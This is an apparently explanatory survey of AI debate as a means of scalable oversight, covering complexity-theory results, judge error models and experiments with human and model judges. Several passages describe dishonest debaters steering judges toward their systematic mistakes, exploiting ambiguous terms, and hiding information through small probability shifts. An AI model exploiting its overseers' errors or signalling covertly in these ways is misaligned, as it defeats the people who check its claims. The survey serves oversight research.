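The main theoretical reply is that the claims put to the judge don't have to be formal. For example, the instructions for the caffeine review in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* tell the AI system to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws.

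Nobody can write a formula for "clear methodological flaw", but the oracle model doesn't need one, because the proof doesn't depend on how the expert arrives at an answer.

Alice now claims that following these instructions gives the answer "yes". The expert's answers determine whether this claim is true. The snapshot debate works as before because the text of the instructions is fixed and they are carried out one step at a time, where some steps are questions to the expert. Russell and Sundaram (1993), in *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE*, stated this result for judges who can read the whole debate, 25 years before anyone proposed debate for training AI.

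An oracle also limits how much reading the judge can avoid. A random oracle's answer to each possible question is fixed by a separate coin flip, so the answers have no pattern for a proof to exploit. Russell and Sundaram proved that, relative to a random oracle, debates in which the judge may read only nᵏ bits, for some fixed k, cannot decide every problem in NP. Alice may need to point to a question much longer than nᵏ characters to which the oracle answers "yes", and the judge can't ask the question without reading it. Debates in which the judge reads only a few dozen bits therefore depend on the disputed step being simple, such as a logic gate, rather than a question to an expert, which somebody would have to read.

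### Why a single prover fails

Instead of listening to a debate, the judge could question a single AI system, which theorists call a prover. The judge may toss coins, and must accept true claims with probability above 2/3 and false ones with probability below 1/3. Without an oracle, a judge using this method can also decide every problem in PSPACE. Adi Shamir proved this result, known as IP = PSPACE, in 1990.

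The proof turns logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These expressions match the logic when x and y are 0 or 1, but they can also be evaluated at other numbers, and the judge uses those extra values to catch lies.

Suppose the prover claims that "x or y" is true for all four combinations of x and y, although it is true for only three.

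1. The judge asks for a formula g(x) that adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1. The correct formula is 1 + x. But g(0) + g(1) has to equal the claimed total of 4, so the prover must give a false formula, such as g(x) = 2.
2. The judge picks a random x from 0 to 100, doing all arithmetic modulo 101. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false formula has at most a 1 in 101 chance of giving the correct value. If the judge picks 37, the prover is now committed to 2, when the correct value is 38.
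3. The judge asks for a formula in y, with x fixed at 37, and picks a random y, say 52.
4. The judge works out 1 − (1 − 37)(1 − 52), which is 84 modulo 101, and compares it with the prover's figure.

We can replace "x or y" with a question to an expert about one of four studies, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11. The expert has an opinion on each of them, but in the last step the judge needs the expert's opinion on a study whose first digit is 37 and whose second digit is 52, which doesn't exist.

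This shows only that Shamir's method fails. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, proved that for almost all oracles every other method fails too. Their example is deciding whether the oracle returns "yes" for an odd number of the questions of length n.

With n = 20, there are about a million questions. If the judge asks the oracle at most 1,000 of them, at least one question has no more than a 0.1 per cent chance of being asked. Reversing the oracle's answer to that question changes the total from odd to even. A dishonest prover can then behave exactly as an honest one did before the change, and the judge's chance of accepting falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. A judge who accepts the true claim two thirds of the time will therefore accept the false one almost as often.

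The halving debate from the prime-counting example settles the same question in 20 rounds. Alice only has to say whether each half contains an odd or even number of yes-answers, instead of giving exact counts.

Bob is useful here because he knows which half is wrong. Chang and colleagues also describe a protocol without him, in which the prover names the midpoint snapshots and the judge tosses a coin to decide which half to examine. This reaches PSPACE relative to every oracle, but only if any difference, however small, between the acceptance rates for true and false claims counts as success. In the example with a million questions, the coin tosses would lead to the false answer about once in a million attempts. Russell and Sundaram proved that if the rates have to differ clearly, debates against an opponent who moves at random decide exactly the same problems as a single prover, relative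 to every oracle.

### Irving's heuristic

Irving drew from these results the heuristic that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety, because a judge can ask people questions but can't write their judgement as a formula and evaluate it at x = 37. Chen and colleagues take this heuristic as a starting point.

Irving described relativisation as necessary but not sufficient for a protocol to be useful. The coin-tossing protocol, for example, works relative to every oracle but would be useless in practice. He limited the heuristic to settings where the judge is something like a person. He thought a counterexample could be good news, because techniques that don't relativise are often more powerful.

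### What the black box still assumes

An oracle removes the need for a formula, but it always gives the same answer to the same string of characters, and people are less consistent.

The theory can deal with some of this inconsistency. In one version of doubly-efficient debate, Alice predicts the probability that the expert would say "yes", and the two debaters generate a random number together to choose the answer. If Bob disputes the probability, the judge asks the expert several times and compares the share of "yes" answers with Alice's prediction. The protocol therefore still works if the expert rejects a borderline study 30 per cent of the time, as long as that rate is stable. If the rate depends on which study the expert read just before, the question has to include that history.

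Wording is a harder problem. Two phrasings of the same question are different inputs to an oracle, and nothing in its definition requires the answers to agree. An expert might say that a study has a clear flaw but, when asked differently, say that it is sound enough to include. If one review's instructions use the first wording and exclude such studies, while another's use the second and include them, the two reviews may reach opposite conclusions about caffeine, even though the theorem applies to both and the honest debater wins each debate.

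Debate in the oracle model therefore establishes what a set of instructions produces when a particular expert answers its questions. Whether that result is true of caffeine depends on the expert and the instructions. If the instructions ignore unpublished trials, an honest Alice will correctly report a misleading result. When Alice proposes the plan herself, the expert has to judge whether each step is justified, which is again a question in ordinary language.

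Even a perfectly consistent expert can give wrong answers, which is a separate problem.

### Words the judge doesn't know

An oracle also has an answer for sentences containing words the person has never seen. Irving and colleagues considered such sentences in 2018, when they imagined a debate about a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob defends the lemma, and the dispute eventually narrows to a short argument from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics.

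1. The free functor from sets to groups is left adjoint to a forgetful functor.
2. Forgetful functors are unique.
3. Left adjoints are unique.
4. So the free functor from sets to groups is unique.

Alice accepts the first three statements and denies the fourth. The judge can rule against her without knowing what a functor is, because the form of the argument is enough to show that if F is the L of G, there is only one G, and G has only one L, then there is only one F. Alice can't switch to denying statement 3, because she has already committed to where the first mistake is.

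This example is also open to the iceberg problem, even though category theory is known for its precision, because the word "unique" is ambiguous. Left adjoints are unique only "up to isomorphism", which means that there can be several different ones with the same structure. Mathematicians have more than one way to construct free groups, and strictly speaking these give different functors. Statements 3 and 4 are both true if "unique" means "unique up to isomorphism", and both false if it means "exactly one". A dishonest debater could accept statement 3 in the looser sense and deny statement 4 in the stricter one, and a judge who doesn't know the subject would have no way to notice the change.

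Irving and colleagues expected the example to make readers uneasy. They asked whether people are good at checking arguments that contain words they don't understand, and whether a debater could slip in a flawed statement that merely looks logical. They also noted that a judge might be able to follow any three consecutive statements of a 100-statement debate but not the whole debate. In theory such a judge is good enough, just as an amateur can decide who won a game of Go by checking that each move is legal and counting the score. But they thought people who judge this way might make more mistakes in practice.

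A deeper worry is that human reasoning constantly uses concepts in ways that people can't formalise, so a judge can't check their use by looking at the form of a sentence. Some arguments may also need methods of reasoning that people don't yet have. Today, a debater who wants to combine several uncertain pieces of evidence may need a judge who understands probability. A future AI system might rely on an equally important method that no human has learned, and it would first have to convince the judge that the method is sound.

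The oracle model helps with only some of these difficulties. It covers standards an expert can apply but can't state, such as what counts as a clear flaw, but it doesn't give the expert new concepts. If an argument depends on a concept the expert lacks, the debaters have to explain it in sentences the expert can already assess, and the theory doesn't show that a short explanation exists.

### Checking a single prover after all

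In an ICML 2026 paper, Chen and colleagues ask when a judge can rely on a single AI system even when the computation uses an oracle. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) established a limit on this in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*. They consider computations that put t questions to a random oracle, and prove that a judge dealing with a single prover can't verify all such computations with a number of questions that grows more slowly than t, even if dishonest provers have limited computing power. Chen and colleagues avoid this limit by making an extra assumption about either the computation or the oracle.

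The protocol for robust computations, whose result survives a small fraction ε of wrong answers, has three steps.

1. The prover carries out the computation, lists every question with the expert's predicted answer, and sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. The prover can't feasibly change the list afterwards.
2. The prover uses standard cryptographic tools to show that the listed answers lead to the claimed result. This step doesn't involve the expert, because it takes the answers as given.
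3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random and puts those questions to the expert.

With ε = 1 per cent, the judge asks 200 questions, whether the list has ten thousand entries or ten million. If more than 1 per cent of the listed answers are wrong, the chance that the judge misses all of them is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, and repeating the check makes that chance much smaller. If no more than 1 per cent are wrong, the result is correct anyway.

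Chen and colleagues argue that it is natural to require robustness, because a conclusion that depends on every human answer being right isn't very meaningful. They suggest that people could make many tasks robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several experts and taking the majority answer. Rephrasing would also reveal cases where the answer depends on the wording. But they haven't tested the protocol, and they leave open which realistic tasks are robust enough. They also assume that the judge has a description of the whole computation, which rules out tasks that nobody knows how to do.

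Another protocol assumes that the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, which has values at numbers like 37 as well as at 0 and 1. The judge then needs to ask only one question, at a randomly chosen point. This can work for a database, because there is a standard way to extend any table of zeros and ones to such a polynomial. Somebody could in principle extend an expert's answers to a million questions in the same way, but they would generally need all million answers to find the value at a random point, and collecting those answers is the work the judge wants to avoid. With a database, somebody trustworthy also has to calculate the value from the whole table, although the protocol counts this as a single question.

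These results don't refute Irving's heuristic, but they weaken the case for debate that people might draw from it. The protocol for robust computations works with every oracle, so it satisfies his condition with only one prover. A second debater is clearly needed only where a few answers can change the result, as in the odd-or-even example. The polynomial protocol doesn't satisfy the condition, since a random oracle isn't a low-degree polynomial, but it might still help to check an AI system's claims about a large database. Irving's restriction to judges who resemble people already allows for such exceptions.

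### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, AI systems can now avoid informal claims almost entirely. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A statement in Lean has a fixed meaning, and the rules of logic guarantee that the steps of a proof establish the conclusion. A small program called the kernel checks every step, so the judge doesn't need a second AI system to find the weak point.

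Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP consists of a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean in 324 files, according to Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026). Readers can know that the final theorem follows without reading all those lines, but somebody still has to read the theorem and the definitions it uses, to make sure that "circuit", for example, means what complexity theorists mean by it. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a commentary on an earlier set of OpenAI proofs, identifies one remaining human step, which is to read the formal statement and decide whether it is the question that matters.

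OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, had an unusually clear target, because the official description of this Millennium Prize problem lists four lettered statements and a proof of any one would settle it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI proved statements C and D, and its model GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify the argument in Lean. The result is that a smooth fluid, initially at rest, can develop a singularity in finite time, at which point the smooth solution breaks down.

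A fluid at rest stays at rest unless something pushes it, so the result must involve an outside force, which statement C allows. Someone who wants to know whether a fluid can break down without one is asking a different question. Lean can't detect the mismatch, because it checks only whether the proof establishes the statement in the file.

The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis is another example. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one the company announced. According to Anthropic's own paper, AI models, not a mechanical check, compared its Lean proof with the printed one. A Lean proof establishes the formal statement it contains, but whether that statement matches the announced theorem is a question in ordinary language.

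Debate might work well for checking whether a definition in Lean matches the intended one. If it doesn't, Bob may be able to produce an example, such as an object that counts as a circuit under the formal definition but that no complexity theorist would call a circuit. The expert then has to judge only that object. In the caffeine review, Lean could check the statistics, but "clear methodological flaw" has no formal definition for Bob to test in this way.

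## What happens to the guarantee when the judge makes mistakes?

The proofs assume that the judge correctly answers the last small question in a debate. Real judges make mistakes, and the debaters choose which question the judge has to answer.

### How one mistake decides a debate

There are 31 primes below 128. Suppose the judge can correctly tell whether each number below 128 is prime, except for 91, which looks prime but equals 7 × 13. Alice claims that there are 32 primes. Each time she splits a range, she adds the extra prime to the count for the half that contains 91 and gives the true count for the other half. If Bob challenges the false count each time, only 91 is left after seven rounds, and Alice wins because the judge rules that 91 is prime. If he challenges a true count instead, he also loses. If Alice truthfully claimed 31, Bob could win by steering the debate to 91, where the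 judge would wrongly reject her count of zero primes.

This judge is right about 99.2 per cent of the numbers, but optimal play still gives the wrong count every time. A single misjudged number would have the same effect in a debate about the primes below 2⁶⁴.

Debaters who picked ranges at random would rarely reach 91, but training rewards winning, so it also rewards finding 91. Successful lies clustered in a 2018 experiment by Irving and colleagues, where the judge was an image classifier recognising a handwritten digit from a few pixels. Given six random pixels, the judge made errors scattered across many pairs of digits. When two debaters chose the pixels, it was right more often overall, but the successful lies were mostly about 8s and 9s. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues thought this was probably because the debaters could only reveal pixels with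 ink, so an honest debater couldn't reveal a gap where an 8 would have a stroke.

Those debaters found the weak spots by searching with full access to the judge, but debaters can also learn them from verdicts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debaters were trained on mathematics with a weaker language model as the judge. The debaters learned to exploit the judge, even though accuracy improved.

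### Independent and systematic errors

Asking more judges helps if their errors are independent. Suppose each of 15 judges is wrong 10 per cent of the time, regardless of what the others say. The majority is wrong only if at least eight of them are, which has probability

Σₖ₌₈¹⁵ C(15, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.00003,

or about 3 in 100,000. If all 15 are instead wrong on the same 10 per cent of questions, so is the majority. Debaters who steer towards those questions can make it wrong far more often than that.

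Panels of language models are much closer to the second case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority agreed with the most common human answer on 72 per cent of 1,000 items, when independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. All nine were wrong on 51 items, although independence predicts fewer than one. Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel of k judges is worth with the formula

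k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above about 2.6.

Copies of a single model are even less independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for juries made up of copies of one Qwen3 model, so by Kohli's formula even an unlimited number of copies would count for less than 1.1 independent votes. A judge can also share its mistakes with the models it is judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer themselves. If both debaters also make that mistake, neither will point it out to the judge.

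Independent errors can still be a problem when a protocol needs thousands of verdicts. In the random-check protocol of Li and colleagues, the example with a sensitivity limit of 4 took about 3,070 runs. If one loss is enough to reject Alice's claim and the judge is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, an honest Alice has a 95 per cent chance of losing at least once. Asking three independent people at the end of each run and taking the majority verdict would reduce that chance to about 1 per cent, but it wouldn't help if all three made the same mistake.

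### A judge whose answers vary at random

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version of doubly-efficient debate for inconsistent judges assumes that each question has a fixed probability of getting a "yes", and that the answer is a new random draw each time somebody asks it. In the caffeine review, one such question would be whether a study has a clear methodological flaw.

1. Alice states the probability that a person would see a flaw, say 75 per cent.
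2. A fresh copy of each debater picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's number.
3. The debaters add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.62 and 0.55 give 0.17.
4. Since 0.17 is below 0.75, Alice records that the study has a flaw and goes on to the next step.
5. If Bob thinks that 75 per cent is wrong, he stops the debate. The judge then puts the question to people many times. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75 per cent, and otherwise Bob wins.

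The result in stage 3 is uniformly random as long as at least one of the two numbers is, so Alice can't choose the random outcomes to suit herself. This solves the problem of noisy simulations that Irving and colleagues described in 2018. The judge doesn't have to ask anyone anything unless Bob objects.

Small errors in the stated probabilities can add up, so the guarantee depends on a constant K. If every probability shifts by at most δ, the probability that the whole computation ends in "yes" shifts by at most Kδ. A computation that asks one question and repeats the answer has K = 1. For one that says "yes" only if 100 separate questions all get a "yes", K is at least about 60, because lowering the probability of a "yes" to each question from 99.9 to 99 per cent lowers the probability of a final "yes" from 90 to 37 per cent.

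If following the instructions directly gives the correct answer more than two thirds of the time, the honest debater wins at least three fifths of the time, and repeating the debate raises this further. The number of human answers needed to settle a dispute grows with K². Even for K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million answers, because it checks the stated probability to within 1/600. A tighter proof would probably allow far fewer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use different constants in a version they checked in Lean.

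*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that the tolerance also lets Alice shift her probabilities slightly without changing the verdict, and that she can use these shifts to convey information about a question the judge never asked. The total amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper proposes an extra check for discrepancies that persist over many rounds, which limits how much she can convey but gives the judge more work.

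A bigger limitation is that the protocol tests only whether Alice has predicted people's answers correctly. If 90 per cent of people see a flaw in a sound study, an honest Alice has to say 90 per cent, and asking more people will confirm her figure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate could work with a judge who is wrong on a limited set of questions.

### Letting Bob overrule the judge

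Irving proposed a partial answer in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution, and that nobody knows which ones. Bob may mark questions that make up at most ε of the distribution. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

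An honest Bob can use this to correct the judge. If all numbers below 128 are equally likely and ε is 1/128, he may mark one number. When Alice claims 32 primes, he wins by marking 91, which the judge wrongly counts as prime. But a dishonest Bob can replace a correct answer with a false one, so Alice needs an argument that still holds after such a change. She can win with "there are at least 25 primes", because changing one answer removes at most one prime, but not with the exact count of 31, because the judge's mistake already makes the count 32.

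Irving concludes that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors. This requirement excludes true claims that depend on a few answers, as do the sensitivity limit of Li and colleagues and the robustness condition of Chen and colleagues.

Choosing the distribution of questions on which to measure the judge's error rate is harder. Suppose a doctor is right on 99 per cent of the questions that doctors normally get. Trained debaters could learn to steer nine out of ten disputes to questions in the other 1 per cent. The doctor would then be wrong in 90 per cent of debates, even though the error rate on normal questions was still 1 per cent. Irving therefore distinguishes the natural distribution of questions from the one that trained debaters produce. Developers can observe the debaters' distribution by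 running them, but they still have to assume that the judge is right on most of it.

A commenter pointed out that if the distribution is very broad, all the questions relevant to one topic may make up less than ε of the total, so Bob could overrule the judge on every one of them. The commenter's example was whether a particular computer program ever stops running, but the same would apply to a debate about a rare disease. The distribution therefore has to be narrow enough to prevent this, and somebody still has to justify the error bound on it.

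Bob's set of marked questions is also far too large to write down. Irving suggested saving a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob has seen the opening question. Whenever the debate reaches a question for the judge, a fresh copy of Cliff says whether it is marked. Anyone can test whether Cliff marks too many questions by asking him about random ones from the distribution. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving didn't know how to avoid this. He was also unsure what would happen if the debaters had limited computing power, since they could then only mark sets of questions that they can describe efficiently.

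A commenter also asked how to measure ε without correct answers to compare with. One suggestion was to use larger teams and more time to get better answers to some of the questions. Another was to raise ε until the system could no longer make progress on its task, then lower it a little. The second method finds how much robustness developers can get while the system still makes progress, which may be less than they need.

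### Error bounds for each check

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) considers a person who reviews a single AI system's claim through a series of small checks. Its guarantee against false claims accounts for the person's mistakes and uses two bounds for each check.

- q is the highest probability that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly.
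- c is the lowest probability that the person carries it out correctly.

The person rejects a claim at the first failed check. A check is sure to catch a false claim only when it would expose the falsehood and the person makes no mistake. A false claim therefore passes a check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q), where c is the probability that the check would expose the falsehood and q is the probability that the person makes a mistake. Multiplying these bounds over the rounds gives an upper bound on the probability that a false claim passes every check, even if the AI system adapts its answers to what has happened so far.

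Suppose that q is 1/2, the AI system always supplies the information needed, and the reviewer wants to accept a false claim at most 5 per cent of the time.

| c | Checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5 | 95% |
| 90% | 6 | 53% |
| 70% | 7 | 8% |

When the human judge makes mistakes, stopping false claims takes only one or two more checks. But the guarantee for true claims can become almost worthless, because a single mistake may be enough to reject a true claim.

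This gets much worse when each check is unlikely to expose a false claim. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. If the organiser checks one requirement at random each time, q is 99 per cent. With c = 90 per cent, the organiser needs 332 passed checks, and the guaranteed chance that a true claim survives them all is less than one in a trillion. Checking all 100 requirements once would be much better.

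The bound c has to hold after every possible dialogue, including one where the AI system gives accurate answers in a form that makes mistakes more likely. If the organiser always misreads times written in a certain format, c is zero for the checks that use that format, and passing them adds no evidence. Zhang and colleagues stress that a success rate averaged over people, rounds or tasks doesn't establish c.

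They haven't measured c for people, and they assumed the values in their examples. They ran simulations in which one language model questioned another. When the model being questioned deliberately defended wrong answers to graduate-level science questions, the questioner accepted 12 of 198, and 18 of 198 when the other model was told that the questioner was a smaller model. In a separate test on a harder exam, without deliberate deception, the questioner in the same pair accepted a larger share of false initial answers (32 per cent) than of true ones (25 per cent). These figures aren't estimates of q or c, because the questioner chose its own questions instead of following prescribed checks.

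### Belief bias

People often judge an argument by whether it fits their beliefs instead of whether it is logically valid. This tendency, which psychologists call belief bias, produces systematic errors when many people share the same false belief. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that if Alice opened with a falsehood the judge already believed, Bob might need premises to rebut her that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. They also expected good debaters to try to make the judge more or less biased, which would help only if bias is easier to reduce than to increase.

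*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a study of debates about COVID-19, suggests that the worry is justified. Accuracy improved by 15.2 per cent among judges with mainstream beliefs but by only 4.7 per cent among sceptical judges, who had more false beliefs to correct.

Irving and colleagues listed five possible remedies: taking a majority vote, giving better judges more weight, changing the instructions or the situation, finding out which questions people judge badly, and training judges. Carro and colleagues tested some of these in experiments with 507 people. The debates were about little-known scientific and technological developments, and roughly half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Weighted voting worked best for panels of people, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, though about a third of the verdicts were still wrong.

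None of the panel methods significantly improved the accuracy of language-model judges. In panels of similar judges that discussed the question, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, but the pattern reversed in more diverse panels. Weighting may not help language-model panels much either. Kohli found that standard weighting methods closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

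The evidence for changing the instructions comes from psychology experiments without AI debaters. Irving and colleagues cite a finding that people do better on science tests when the instructions focus on what is known instead of what they believe. Studies found conflicting results on whether time pressure affects belief bias.

Carro and colleagues found that people who were very confident after a debate were more likely to be right, so confidence gives some indication of which verdicts to trust. Each person in their experiments judged only one debate, so the results don't show whether practice helps. Agreement among language models is less informative than it looks, since Kohli's nine judges were wrong on 9 per cent of the items where they all agreed. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda still lists confidence weighting, pooling judgements, discussion and extra time as open problems.

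### What to measure about a judge

Each theorem requires different evidence about the judge.

| Result | What the judge must be like | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | Right on every question the debate can reach | Every such question, since a sample could miss the one that matters |
| Debate with a randomly varying judge | Gives each answer with a stable probability, and is reliable enough that following the instructions usually leads to the truth | How stable the answers are, and how often the full procedure is right |
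| Irving's 2025 proposal | Wrong on at most a fraction ε of some distribution | The error rate on that distribution |
| Zhang and colleagues' protocol | Carries out each check correctly with probability at least c, whatever came before | The lowest success rate against a system that tries to cause mistakes |

If a judge answers 3,000 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, we can be 95 per cent confident that the judge's error rate on questions of that kind is below about 0.1 per cent. To test a judge for debate, the questions should come from disputes that trained debaters bring to the judge. The result may stop applying if the debaters keep learning, because they may find new weaknesses. Developers would also have to give several judges the same questions to see how often they get the same ones wrong. The error rate matters during training too, because in a model of debate training,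 the number of mistakes can far exceed the number of misjudged rounds that cause them.

Judges with the same overall accuracy can differ in ways that debaters could exploit. *Can we trust the judge* proposes modelling human judges with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell true claims from false ones from a tendency to say "yes". Suppose one judge accepts 95 per cent of true claims and 35 per cent of false ones, while another accepts 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. If half the claims are true, both judges are right 80 per cent of the time, but a dishonest debater has a much better chance of getting the first judge to accept a false claim.

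Measuring any of these error rates requires questions with known answers. Developers can get some by giving experts far more time than the judge has, or access to information that the judge can't see. For questions that no expert can settle, developers would have to extrapolate from easier ones, and the judge's errors may well be different on the harder questions.

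## Do experiments with real judges bear the theory out?

Theorem 1 is proved for ideal players, so experiments can't contradict it, but they can show whether real debaters and judges resemble those players closely enough for debate to be useful. If they do, four things should happen.

- Honest debaters win more often than dishonest ones.
- Judges do better with a debate than with a single adviser.
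- Longer debates settle questions that shorter ones leave open.
- The advantage persists as the debaters become more capable.

Researchers use the term "consultancy" for a setup in which one system argues for an answer and nobody argues against it. This makes it the practical counterpart of NP, where the judge checks one proof.

### Handwritten digits with most of the pixels hidden

Irving and colleagues ran their 2018 experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole image. One defended the true label and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, six in total. The judge then chose whichever of the two labels looked more likely. A search program, not a trained model, chose each debater's moves, simulating 10,000 continuations before each one.

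The judge named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time with six random pixels, and 88.9 per cent of the time with debate. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 per cent. In these debates, the dishonest debater could pick the most promising of the nine false labels but had to announce it at the start. When the dishonest debater didn't have to commit to a label, the honest debater won only 74.4 per cent of games with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four.

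The honest debater therefore had an advantage in this game. But the experiment compared debate with random pixels, not with pixels chosen by a single adviser, so it doesn't show how much the opponent contributed.

The digit experiment also tests hidden information, not computational difficulty. Recognising a digit takes very little computation, and an ordinary classifier that sees the whole image is right about 99 per cent of the time. The judge did badly only because it couldn't see most of the image. In the proof of Theorem 1, the judge has the whole question from the start but lacks the time to work out the answer. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that they had replaced "thinks better" with "knows more". Going from four pixels to six doesn't isolate the effect of extra moves, because each move also shows the judge more of the image.

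### Debates about a story the judge can't read

The main early experiments in ordinary language also hid information from the judge. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. In the best-known versions, the debaters could read the story and quote from it, while the judge saw only the debate.

In the first experiments, which Parrish and colleagues reported in two 2022 papers, neither one-turn nor two-turn debates helped people answer the questions. Michael and colleagues tested longer debates between people in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Human judges were right in 84 per cent of debates, compared with 74 per cent of consultancies, in which a single adviser defended the wrong answer half the time. Debate showed no such benefit when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

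Khan and colleagues got better results from language models a year later, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). With debate, model judges were right 76 per cent of the time and human judges 88 per cent. Judges with neither the story nor a debate were right 48 and 60 per cent of the time, respectively. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, for instance by generating several arguments and keeping the one the judge liked best. This was the first good evidence that debate's advantage persists as debaters improve.

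With a single adviser, more persuasion made judges less accurate. Julian Michael, in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, attributes part of this contrast to a gullible judge, which believed the adviser about 90 per cent of the time. He and his colleagues therefore trained a better-calibrated judge and then trained a model to debate against copies of itself. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Michael says that no other arrangement they tried improved accuracy significantly.

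These results support three of the four predictions, but only for questions the judge could have answered by reading the story. When Khan and colleagues let the judge see the text, the advantage shrank, which suggests that much of the debaters' help came from finding the right passage.

### Debates with nothing hidden

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. The debaters were more capable models than the judge, and on these tasks they saw no text that the judge couldn't see. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the adviser's side at random. However, it didn't consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

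Assigning sides at random makes consultancy a weak baseline for debate, because half the time the adviser has to defend an answer it would not have given. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a stronger model instead proposed its own solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. In the debates, a second copy of the same model was then free to agree or disagree. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

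Debate beat consultancy for three of the five pairs of models tested, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. For the other two pairs it made no measurable difference. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Adding a second adviser who also argued for a solution of its own didn't close the gap, so the benefit doesn't seem to come just from using more computation.

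In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of checking them. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed for one of those two pairs, the judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent under consultancy, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with a critic.

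A month later, in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the same researchers added mathematics problems and described the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of judge capability. This resembles the threshold that Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018. But the researchers' previous paper had found that the judge's raw capability didn't predict which pairs would benefit, and five pairs are too few to decide between the explanations.

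The successes may show only that the judges deferred to a better-informed critic, since their scores ended up within three points of the critic's own. Deferring works when the critic is honest, as an untrained critic mostly will be. Theorem 1 describes a more demanding case, in which the judge reaches the truth even though the debaters argue only to win.

### People as judges

Carro and colleagues used claims about obscure scientific and technical developments, relying on gaps in the judges' own knowledge rather than hiding information from them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Human judges chose the true statement 41.3 per cent of the time before the debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

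Debate helped these judges, but their final accuracy was less than eight points above the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two statements. They also started lower than the consultancy group. The published percentages fit groups of about 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small, a gap like the one between the final accuracies would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related claim that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy on that claim rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent. They describe this as a transfer of the benefit, but the change wasn't statistically significant.

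*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the study of COVID-19 claims, found a similar contrast. Human accuracy rose by 6.9 per cent after debates and fell by 1.3 per cent after consultancies. After debates, language models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for the human judges. That difference is weak evidence about debate itself, because the models may have known more about COVID-19.

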